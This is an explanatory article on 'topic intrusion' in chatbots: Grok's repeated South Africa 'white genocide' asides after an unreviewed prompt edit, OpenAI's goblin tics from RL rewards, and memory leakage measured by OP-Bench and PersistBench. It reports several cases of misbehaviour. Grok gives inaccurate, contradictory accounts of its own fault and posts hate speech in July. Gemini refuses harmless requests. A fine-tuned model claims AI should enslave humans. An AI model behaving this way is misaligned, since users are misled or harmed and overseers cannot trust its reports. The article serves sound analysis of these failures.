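# Unprompted topic intrusion in deployed language models

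## What topic intrusion is and where it can enter a system

Topic intrusion is a fault in which a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's answers, repeatedly raises one subject when the user's request gives no reason for it. In a well-known case from May 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a comment beginning "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa, some claim it's real" and went on to discuss farm attacks and the views of courts. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) reproduces the exchange. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then turned to attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start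 Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Wired reporters quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* found the same thing in replies about cuts to Medicaid, with Grok often starting on topic and then veering off it.

Topic intrusion occurs when a system keeps raising the same subject across many unrelated requests and nothing in the users' messages gives a reason for it. A single irrelevant remark about South Africa does not qualify, because it could have almost any cause, including chance in how a model picks its words. Repeated remarks about South Africa do not qualify either if the users asked about South African land law. Irrelevant answers on many different subjects suggest that the system is confused in general, which is a different problem.

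A topic is an intrusion if nothing in the user's message gives a reason to raise it, even if a reason exists elsewhere. If hidden text instructs a chatbot to raise a subject, the chatbot is in one sense following instructions, but a user who asked about HBO still gets an intrusion. The definition is therefore based on what users see, whatever the cause.

Applying the definition takes some judgement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. This is a weak example of topic intrusion because Fisher is a plausible subject in a philosophy discussion. Anthropic also ran 200 conversations per model in which two copies of the model talked to each other for 30 turns, with no task beyond an invitation to act freely. Consciousness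 was the dominant topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The definition does not cover this case because there was no request to which consciousness could be irrelevant.

### Neighbouring faults

An intrusion can be factually accurate, so fact-checking a reply may not catch it. Grok's aside in its answer to the HBO question included the accurate point that courts do not accept the genocide claim, but that point was as irrelevant to the question as the rest of the aside.

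The two faults are harder to tell apart when a system is failing in several ways at once. In December 2025, after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok answered a question about the technology company Oracle with a summary of the shooting. The episode's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists misidentified footballers and a question about the abortion pill mifepristone that Grok answered with information about acetaminophen in pregnancy. Bondi Beach recurred in unrelated replies, but a system that attached answers to the wrong questions would produce much the same record on a day when many people were asking about Bondi Beach. xAI had offered no explanation when Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again* appeared, so the episode could be an example of either fault.

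Flattery differs from intrusion in where its content comes from. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of recurring habits in chatbot prose, identifies sycophancy by signs such as unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise and reversals under pressure without new evidence. These all take their material from the user, whereas an intruding model brings up the same subject whether a user shares a business plan or a poem.

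A change of persona can also affect unrelated requests without introducing a subject of its own. The standard example is emergent misalignment, described in a research abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*. Researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. On prompts unrelated to coding, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The training had changed the model's character, which showed on whatever subject came up. The distinction between an altered persona and an intruding subject is less clear in Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic altered to dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it would typically describe itself as the bridge.

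Topic intrusion is hardest to distinguish from habits of style. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The overused word "delve" fits that definition, but using it in an answer about tax law introduces no new subject. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. A goblin metaphor is a habit of style because it can go into an explanation of anything, but it also introduces the same creature each time, one the user never mentioned. It therefore satisfies all three conditions for topic intrusion and counts as both intrusion and a tic.

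### How a chatbot produces an answer

These cases look alike on the screen and have quite different origins. To see why, it helps to follow one answer through the system.

The product first assembles a text that begins with the system prompt, which the operator (the company running the product) places before the user's message and which applies to the whole conversation. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, which includes instructions not to assist with violent crimes and, in certain cases, to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*. Many products then add memory, which consists of stored facts about the user that the product inserts into the prompt of later conversations. Dobson (2026) stresses in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* that this does not change the underlying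 model. The model appears to remember because software has inserted selected summaries of old conversations into its prompt. The current conversation follows, ending with the user's latest message, so the user may have written only a small part of the assembled text.

Software then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the final layer's output to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

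What each layer does to the vectors depends on the weights, a very large set of numbers that training has fixed in advance. They are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. In symbols,

$$P(\text{next token}) = f_W(T)$$

where $T$ is all the text so far, $W$ is the weights, and the activations are the intermediate results in working out $f$.

Topic intrusion is a shift in these probabilities, and the shift need not be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation of a software bug contains five points where a playful noun would fit, and that "goblin" has a 0.01% chance at each. About one answer in 2,000 will contain the word. If the chance rises to 2%, the share becomes $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly one answer in ten. The effect can also compound within an answer, because once "goblin" appears, it becomes part of $T$ and makes further uses of the word more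 likely.

### Three places of entry

A subject can get into the calculation through the text $T$, through the activations, or through the weights $W$.

The easiest route to picture is through the text the model is given. In a statement that 404 Media added to its story, xAI attributed the Grok bot's South Africa replies on X in May 2025 to an unauthorised change to its prompt. A line in a system prompt affects every conversation in that product, and deleting it stops it from affecting new ones. Memory affects one user at a time. Google warns of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, its announcement of a feature that draws on a user's own Google data. Google also says there that it trains the model to look up a detail such as a licence plate number, not to learn the number itself. This suggests that the personal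 details reach the model through the text rather than the weights.

A topic can enter through a model's activations, which can be changed while the model runs. Researchers have found directions in activation space, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts. Activation steering changes the activations, for example by turning a feature up, without retraining the model. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly with Golden Gate Claude, which would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. Anthropic explained that it had not added a system prompt telling Claude to pretend or fine-tuned the model on extra data. This kind of intrusion requires access to the model's internals, and the only publicly known case was deliberate.

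The weights change only through training. After a long first phase on a huge body of text, developers continue with fine-tuning, which is further training of the existing model. It takes two main forms:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers, so a subject that turns up too often in the examples becomes more probable.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A subject can gain ground here without anyone having written it into an example, provided the scoring happens to favour it.

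OpenAI traced its models' unprompted mentions of goblins to reinforcement learning rewards, and said that supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers could spread them further. When training puts this kind of habit in the weights, it carries over to every product that uses the model, including those with entirely different system prompts.

The answer itself does not show which of these happened. When the news site Mediaite asked Grok about the South Africa replies, Grok gave a detailed answer that attributed them to a fine-tuning update that had given too much weight to a "topic cluster" (*Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025). xAI attributed them to the prompt. A model generates an account of its own fault through the same next-token calculation as everything else it writes, and that calculation gives it no record of what engineers recently changed.

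Inspecting a model's activations also does not establish how a topic entered the system. Anthropic found traces of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, another name that Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly brings up, in the model's activations during discussions of consciousness. But a topic must pass through the activations before it reaches the output, whether it came from the prompt or the weights, so finding it there shows only that it is active.

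Outsiders have less evidence about where an intrusion enters a system. In May 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude was telling users to go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that the model was repeating phrases from its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested a hidden system prompt or a tendency to end conversations as they approach the maximum length the model can handle. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Waiting for a new model would make sense if the cause were in the weights, but McAllister did not say that it was.

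### Counting mentions

Whatever the cause, somebody has to establish that a subject is turning up too often, and "too often" needs a measure. Wu and colleagues propose two, each calculated separately for a given model, language and kind of task. Take $N$ responses and a pattern $p$, which may be a phrase or a subject. The incidence is the share of responses that contain it:

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}$$

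The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For the other measure a reader examines each response containing the pattern and sets $A_{i,p} = 1$ if at least one occurrence is unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 if none is. The contextually unwarranted incidence is then

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

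For a given subject, $U$ is the unwarranted mention rate. Its denominator is all $N$ responses, including those that never mention the subject, so $U$ cannot exceed $I$.

An invented example shows why incidence alone misleads. A chatbot gives 10,000 answers on each of three days: an ordinary day, the day of a South African election, and a day when someone has added a faulty line to the system prompt.

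| Day | Answers mentioning South Africa | Of these, out of place | Incidence | Unwarranted mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Election | 400 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Faulty prompt | 250 | 152 | 2.5% | 1.52% |

An engineer who tracked only incidence would investigate election day, when mentions quadrupled because users were asking about the election. The day of the fault would look like a smaller rise of the same kind. The unwarranted mention rate ranks the two days correctly, doubling on election day, from two answers to four, and rising 76-fold on the day of the fault.

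OpenAI encountered this problem in practice when it searched GPT-5.5's training data for creature words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics like the goblins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate, and counting words can't distinguish the two.

The better measure takes more work because someone has to read the answers. Wu and colleagues recommend giving annotators examples of both appropriate use and errors. They also want studies to report how often annotators agree and how long the responses are, since a longer answer has more room for any pattern to appear. Even with these steps, $U$ counts an answer with one stray mention of a goblin the same as an answer entirely about goblins. The review proposes the two formulas as a protocol for future studies and contains no new measurements.

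### Public cases

In the table, "disclosed" means the company has named the cause, "inferred" means the available evidence points to one, and "unknown" means nobody has established it. The Gemini entry is based on Google's warning about its own feature, not on a specific reported incident.

| Date | Product | Subject | Place of entry | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | Golden Gate Bridge | Activations | Disclosed (deliberate) | Anthropic |
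| May 2025 | Grok on X | "White genocide" in South Africa | System prompt | Disclosed | 404 Media |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | Goblins, gremlins and other creatures | Weights | Disclosed | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Grok on X | Bondi Beach shooting | Unknown | Unknown | Engadget |
| January 2026 | Gemini with Personal Intelligence | The user's personal details | Text of the prompt | Inferred | Google |
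| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mark Fisher | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Claude | The user's need for sleep | Unknown | Unknown | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

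## Instructions in the system prompt: Grok and South Africa in May 2025

Grok's replies about South Africa are the best-documented public case of topic intrusion caused by a system prompt. xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt and gave the time of the change, but it did not release the altered text. Any explanation of how one instruction affected answers about baseball is therefore partly inference.

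### The course of the incident

South African farm attacks were already in the news that week. On Monday 12 May 2025 the United States welcomed a first group of white South Africans as refugees. On Tuesday Musk shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. X users asked Grok whether this was true, and Grok replied that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

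According to xAI, someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time (6:15 a.m. Eastern) on Wednesday 14 May. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that users noticed the strange answers that afternoon, which was at least five and a half hours after the change. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

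Grok brought up South Africa in response to requests that had little in common. One user posted a photograph of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Another asked for a message from Pope Leo XIV to be explained in terms of the video game Fortnite, and Grok gave a competent explanation followed by two sentences on South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a question about a wrestling match. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and its reply began with the claim of white genocide. When users pointed out that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologise and immediately return to South Africa.

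Nobody has published an unwarranted mention rate for that day. NBC News found more than 20 such replies to unrelated questions, according to The Daily Beast, but that count doesn't give a rate without the number of replies examined. VentureBeat gave only an impression, writing of "nearly every thread". Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) noted that several of the replies were no longer visible on X by Wednesday evening. It also mentioned screenshots of similar exchanges from "the past few days", which Axios could not immediately verify. If any of those were genuine and older than Wednesday, a change made on Wednesday morning cannot explain them.

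The replies became less frequent within hours and had apparently stopped by Thursday. xAI made its first public comment on Thursday evening, nearly two days after the change, posting that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its response bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's code review. xAI did not name the person who made it. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had been promoting the same claims, but said it had no proof.

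### How one line reaches every answer

A system prompt accompanies every request, so Grok processed the new line along with every question it answered while the change was live, including the one about HBO. A language model works out which lines of the prompt are relevant anew for each answer, as part of the same calculation that picks the next word, with no separate step to remove irrelevant lines.

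Grok's public reply to the landscape photograph shows that a model can correctly judge a subject irrelevant and still raise it. Grok wrote that the question was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate", then referred to a "broader topic implied" and discussed farm attacks anyway.

How often this happens should depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. Compare two invented lines:

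- "When asked about farm attacks in South Africa, say that the evidence is disputed."
- "Make sure your answers reflect the view that the evidence on South African farm attacks is disputed."

The first instruction has a condition that a question about HBO doesn't meet, so a model that follows instructions well will not mention South Africa. The second has no condition. Read literally, it requires even an answer about HBO to mention South Africa, so a model that follows instructions well is *more* likely to intrude. Most people would apply the second instruction only where it made sense, but its wording doesn't include that limit.

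xAI has used the conditional form elsewhere. On his weblog the programmer Simon Willison quotes an addition to the published prompt of Grok 4, a later model, which opens "If the query is interested in your own identity, behavior, or preferences". The line goes on to tell the model not to trust web sources about itself and to avoid searching for them. xAI later had to append the words "even when asked".

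A condition reduces the problem without removing it. Language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", as the researcher Patrick Hall put it in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and on a busy service small error rates add up. Let $r$ be the share of requests for which the subject is relevant, and let $e$ be the probability that the model raises it in answer to a request for which it is not. The unwarranted mention rate is then

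$$U = (1 - r)\,e$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot answers a million requests a day and that one in a thousand concerns South Africa. If the model misapplies a conditional instruction once in every thousand unrelated requests, it produces 999 stray replies, about as many as the 1,000 proper ones. If the instruction has no condition and the model mentions South Africa in 30% of unrelated answers, it produces 299,700 stray replies. Almost all requests are unrelated to any given subject, so $U$ is very nearly equal to $e$, and a rule that looks reliable when tested only on relevant questions can fail many times a day in deployment.

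Merely mentioning something in a prompt, without any instruction about it, can also affect unrelated answers, an effect called semantic leakage.

### What is known about the wording

The longer version of the instruction that circulates in public came from Grok itself. Platformer reported that Grok generated what it presented as the altered text for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes two phrases that Grok's output attributed to its prompt. One told the bot to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real", and the other to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". If the quotations are accurate, the instruction was unconditional, which would largely explain why Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations.

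There is some reason to take Grok's account of its instructions seriously. A model's system prompt, unlike the history of its training, is part of the text it processes, so the model can copy it out. Three months earlier, Grok had correctly described an instruction in its prompt to users. In February 2025, X users found that the prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line had existed and said the company had removed it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

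But a model can also compose a plausible prompt that never existed, and by Wednesday afternoon Grok could draw on public accounts of the incident. Its answers to CNBC cited X posts and news reports about its own behaviour, and concluded that the circumstances pointed to "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". That is a guess from the news, and the vague reference to "training data" suggests that Grok was not copying the answer from its prompt. By Thursday morning, Grok's answers to CNBC denied that anybody had programmed it to endorse any such idea. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) prints an answer in which Grok again claimed that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative. Mediaite received the fine-tuning explanation. These accounts contradict one another, and once xAI had restored the old prompt, Grok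 no longer had an altered line to copy.

The replies match only half of the circulating text. Grok raised the subject whatever the question was, but it did not accept the narrative as real. The Fortnite reply stated that courts dismiss white genocide as a myth, and the HBO reply ended with scepticism about "both narratives". Other lines in the prompt may explain this. The version that xAI published on Thursday contained the sentence "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others. A prompt that instructed Grok both to believe the narrative and to be sceptical could well have produced the muddled tone of the replies.

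xAI's description points in a slightly different direction. A "specific response on a political topic" sounds like something written for questions about that topic. Golbeck came to a similar view from the outside. She noticed that the replies made nearly identical points each time, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" a response and by mistake caused it to appear far more often than intended. On this reading the line had a condition that failed, or its author never thought to include one.

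On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. A user had asked about the figure, so the reply was not an intrusion, but according to DeepLearning.AI, xAI attributed it to the same unauthorised change. If so, either the change contained more than the single response about South Africa that xAI described, or an instruction to doubt the accepted view on one subject affected another. The Decoder considered the second possibility and noted that the bot had reportedly been instructed to question mainstream narratives in general.

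There is good evidence that the subject entered through the prompt, but the prompt's exact wording remains unconfirmed. The phrase "even if the query is unrelated" would explain the replies neatly, but a model would also be likely to invent it if asked to explain replies that people were already calling unrelated.

### Explanations that did not involve the prompt

While the replies were still appearing, 404 Media asked two researchers what might be causing them. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought xAI was simply adding text about white genocide before every user message. He reasoned that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer than this "haphazard" job appeared to have taken.

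Guzdial was right that the intrusion came from the system prompt, but a later case weakens his first reason. The goblin references in OpenAI's models came from training, and they appeared in answers that had nothing to do with goblins. His second reason is better, since training a model to hold one person's opinion takes time, whereas editing a prompt takes minutes. But a sudden change is weaker evidence of a prompt edit than it looks, because a company can train a model privately for weeks and then deploy it all at once.

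Riedl also pointed to the system prompt but did not rule out two other causes. One was fine-tuning that had over-fitted, so the model applied a newly learned pattern far too widely. The other was activation steering, the technique behind Golden Gate Claude. Riedl said nobody does that by accident, so steering would have meant that someone at xAI had intended to make the bot obsessed. Platformer noted that steering would also have taken far more work than editing some text.

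xAI's disclosure supports the prompt explanation over both of these. It is a company's account of its own failure, and no outside party has confirmed it by examining the system. But xAI had little to gain by inventing this particular cause. A prompt edited without review is an embarrassing thing to admit, particularly for the second time in three months, and the explanation fits the abrupt start and the equally abrupt end.

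### The promised controls and the July failure

In the same statement xAI promised three changes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

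xAI kept the first promise at once, at least in form. The GitHub page of xAI lists a public repository called grok-prompts, which it describes as containing the prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X.

Less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI again blamed the prompt, in an explanation reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had added old instructions that it no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours.

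This time xAI disclosed much more. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad behaviour stopped, and they blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

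The three lines are instructions about manner and don't mention Hitler or any other subject. Like an unconditional instruction about South Africa, they applied too broadly. "Reflect that in your response" is harmless under a post about gardening, but it also applies under a post by an extremist because nobody wrote an exception.

The July failure shows that the promise to publish prompts had not worked as described. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for the line about offending people in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. The public had been reviewing a different text from the one the bot was using. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An incomplete record can also mislead people about the cause of a failure. In an early explanation of the July replies,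 PolitiFact pointed to changes that xAI had made to its public instructions over the 4 July weekend, but the lines that xAI eventually blamed had come in through the code.

Even an exact copy of the prompt would not fully explain Grok's behavior. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The outlet inferred that the company was also using other means of control, such as fine-tuning. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those as well.

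It is harder to say how well the review process worked. In July, a code update restored the old lines to Grok's prompt without anyone having to edit the prompt file. A check limited to edits of that file would have missed the change, while a check of the full assembled text sent to the model might have caught it. xAI did not say which kind it had.

Sixteen hours is a long time for a bot that posts in public. xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately, but the 16 hours ran until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, so Grok stayed live for at least three hours after the company knew. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* quotes a post in which xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly. Users had also done this in February and May, and the monitoring team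 was supposed to make the company less dependent on them.

### Gemini's images and the Bondi Beach replies

An adjustment can misfire in the same way without involving a political opinion or an unauthorised employee. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically absurd pictures, including Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. Google wanted a request for "football players" to return people of more than one ethnicity, which is reasonable because the request doesn't specify one. Raghavan (2024) explained for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

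This is another case of the missing condition, but it involves an attribute of the people in a picture rather than a subject of conversation. DiResta writes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that even users who specifically asked for male popes or white Founding Fathers sometimes got the adjustment, and concludes that something between the request and the result was overriding what they had asked for.

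Google explained fairly well what went wrong, but not where in the system it happened. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) took Google to mean fine-tuning, which would place the fault in the weights. Google's post mentions only "tuning", which could also cover hidden instructions. xAI's statement of May 2025 identified the system prompt as the location but did not disclose the instruction.

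The Bondi Beach replies of December 2025 came with no explanation of either kind. When Gizmodo asked xAI for comment for *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025), it received the company's automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Taken alone, the question about Oracle that Grok answered with a summary of the shooting looks just like the question about HBO, but the surrounding replies look different. On the same morning, Grok described a video of a bystander tackling a gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. When a user wanted to verify a claim about British law enforcement, Grok discussed Project 2025 (a set of conservative policy proposals for the US government) and the odds of Kamala Harris running for president again.

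In May, Grok usually answered the question and then brought up South Africa, but in December it often didn't answer the question at all. This makes mismatched answers the more likely fault in December, though a faulty search tool, a mix-up between conversations or a damaged prompt could each have caused what happened that morning. xAI has not said whether any of these was the cause.

### Reading the cause from the symptoms

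The symptoms rule out some causes. CNBC reproduced the May replies from several X accounts, so the cause was not Grok's stored memory of one user. The fault began and ended within about a day, so xAI must have been able to reverse it quickly. That is consistent with a change to a prompt or a steering setting, or a switch between two versions of a model. Golbeck observed that the replies kept making the same points, as they would if they came from a shared line of text. This is weaker evidence than she suggested, because Golden Gate Claude also kept returning to one subject, although Anthropic had given it no such line.

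A controlled comparison would have narrowed the possible causes further. Developers can use Grok models through xAI's API with their own system prompt. While the bot on X was still misbehaving, someone could have sent the HBO question to the same model many times through the API. If the answers had not mentioned South Africa, the most likely cause would have been the bot's prompt or some other part of the software around the model. If they had still mentioned it, the weights or steering would have become more likely causes. The test works only while the fault lasts and only if both products run exactly the same version of the model, which outsiders can rarely verify.

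Tests of this kind cannot show what the person who changed the prompt intended. That person may have wanted South Africa in every answer, or may have wanted a particular reply to questions about South Africa and worded the instruction carelessly. Either could have led to the answer about HBO. Distinguishing between them would require the altered text and the record of who submitted it, and xAI has released neither.

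## Saved memories and other irrelevant text in the prompt

Unlike the altered line in Grok's system prompt, a saved memory affects only conversations with the user it describes, and it doesn't have to contain an instruction. A statement such as "User likes hiking" can affect answers to questions unrelated to hiking.

### How a remark becomes a stray mention

A hypothetical user has a wisdom tooth out in March and asks a chatbot for soup recipes. In October the same user asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement, and the draft contains a joke about soft food. For that to happen, the product must have saved a fact from the first conversation, selected it for the new one and inserted it into the prompt. The model must then have used the fact when it should have ignored it.

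Software decides what to save. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may extract memories after each message and Claude at the end of a session. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT can also carry over details from uploaded files and connected apps. The saved entry is usually a short statement that the user never wrote. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) describes such a record as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". An error at this step can turn a week of eating soup in March into the entry "User prefers soft food", which is no longer true in October.

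The simplest products give the model the user's whole list of memories every time. Others convert the new question and each memory into vectors called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and pick the memories closest to the question. This can fail when two different things share a word. Carrigan (2026) was baffled when GPT-5.2 discussed a different book from the one at hand, then realised that it must have come from a project in another conversation a month earlier. Carrigan guessed that the word "book" had triggered the mix-up. GPT-5.2 agreed when asked, but its agreement is no better evidence than Grok's accounts of itself.

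The product then inserts the memories into the prompt, which can strip them of context. In a bare list, the memory about soup has no date, and nothing shows that the serious nut allergy listed next to it matters more.

In the last step, the model determines whether a memory is relevant. It can get this wrong even when the memory is accurate and properly dated, just as it can misjudge the relevance of a line in the system prompt.

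In two anecdotes from 2026 that fit this pattern, Claude reportedly brought up a user's early rising and a past loss of appetite where neither was relevant. Nobody has established how often this happens, and it is impossible to tell which step went wrong without the stored entries and the full prompts.

### Why company-wide counts miss these intrusions

A company that counts words across all its users would probably not notice these stray mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million users each get ten answers a day, and that for 1% of these users, a saved memory causes a stray mention in one answer out of five. That makes 20,000 faulty answers a day, or 20 per subject if they are spread evenly over 1,000 subjects. Soft food might come up in 10,000 answers a day for ordinary reasons, so 20 more would be too few to stand out from the daily variation, even though the user with the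 wisdom tooth sees soft food mentioned in a fifth of their answers.

To find these cases, a company has to compare each answer with that user's memories and check whether it mentions any of them out of place. Three research groups have built tests that do roughly this. Each gave models facts about a user, asked questions that did not call for those facts, and had another language model grade the answers.

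### What the tests count

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test items based on long-running conversations involving 20 speakers. It divides "over-personalization" into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. The irrelevance items include questions entirely outside the user's interests, such as when a user the assistant remembers as a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others are "baiting" questions, which sound related to one of the user's interests but are not about the user.

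Each of PersistBench's 500 items has a question and 4 to 16 memories. The benchmark measures "cross-domain leakage", in which memories from one area of life, such as education, inappropriately influence an answer about another, such as health. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called PRISK, which uses past conversations and a profile of ten attributes, including age, profession and health. PRISK counts any profile detail that has no bearing on the question as "irrelevant personalization".

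| Test | What fails | Relevant items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP-Bench | Unnecessary use of the user's memories or profile | 418 of 1,700 | GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 99.8 without memory to between 37.7 and 68.3 with it |
| PersistBench | Inappropriate influence from another area of life | 200 of 500 | Median failure rate of 53% across 18 models |
| PRISK | Superfluous references to the profile | Part of a set of 3,000 | Average score falls by 45.9% across 13 models when they have both profile and memories |

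The definitions give the same result for the soft-food joke but differ on less obvious cases. OP-Bench and PRISK would fail an answer about headaches that included an irrelevant remark about the user's bad knee, but PersistBench would probably not count the remark as leakage because both subjects are medical. However, PersistBench can fail an answer distorted by a memory even if the answer never mentions that memory.

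All three tests grade answers one at a time, so a failed item shows only a single stray mention, which isn't enough to count as an intrusion. OP-Bench's repetition category measures how similar a model's answers are across related questions about one of the user's interests. Mentioning that interest may be reasonable in those answers, so this category doesn't measure intrusion either.

### How much irrelevant memory gets through

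The median failure rate of 53% in PersistBench is not the rate an ordinary user would experience. Pulipaka and colleagues built the items with a search that favoured combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail. Each model also answered every leakage question three times and failed the item if any answer was bad. If the three attempts are independent, a model that fails 53% of items gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time. The lower figure applies if every item is equally hard, since $1 - 0.78^3 \approx 0.53$, and the upper one applies if the model gives a bad answer to each item either every time or never.

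In a control experiment that better reflects ordinary use, the researchers shuffled the memories at random among the questions, and failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Most memories are evidently much less likely to leak than the ones the search selected.

The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 failing 4% of the leakage items and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failing 91%. A low failure rate can mean that a model makes little use of memory. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the leakage items, but it failed 53% of the items where it was supposed to use a memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and 2%, which shows that a model can do well on both.

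In OP-Bench, agents with memory scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower overall than the same agents without it. The overall score gives equal weight to irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition, so only a third of it measures stray mentions. Irrelevance scores can fall further than the overall score. With MemU, a memory system that summarises past conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score fell by 53%, while the average of its two irrelevance scores fell by 75%. Simple retrieval of past text lowered scores less than systems that summarise the user.

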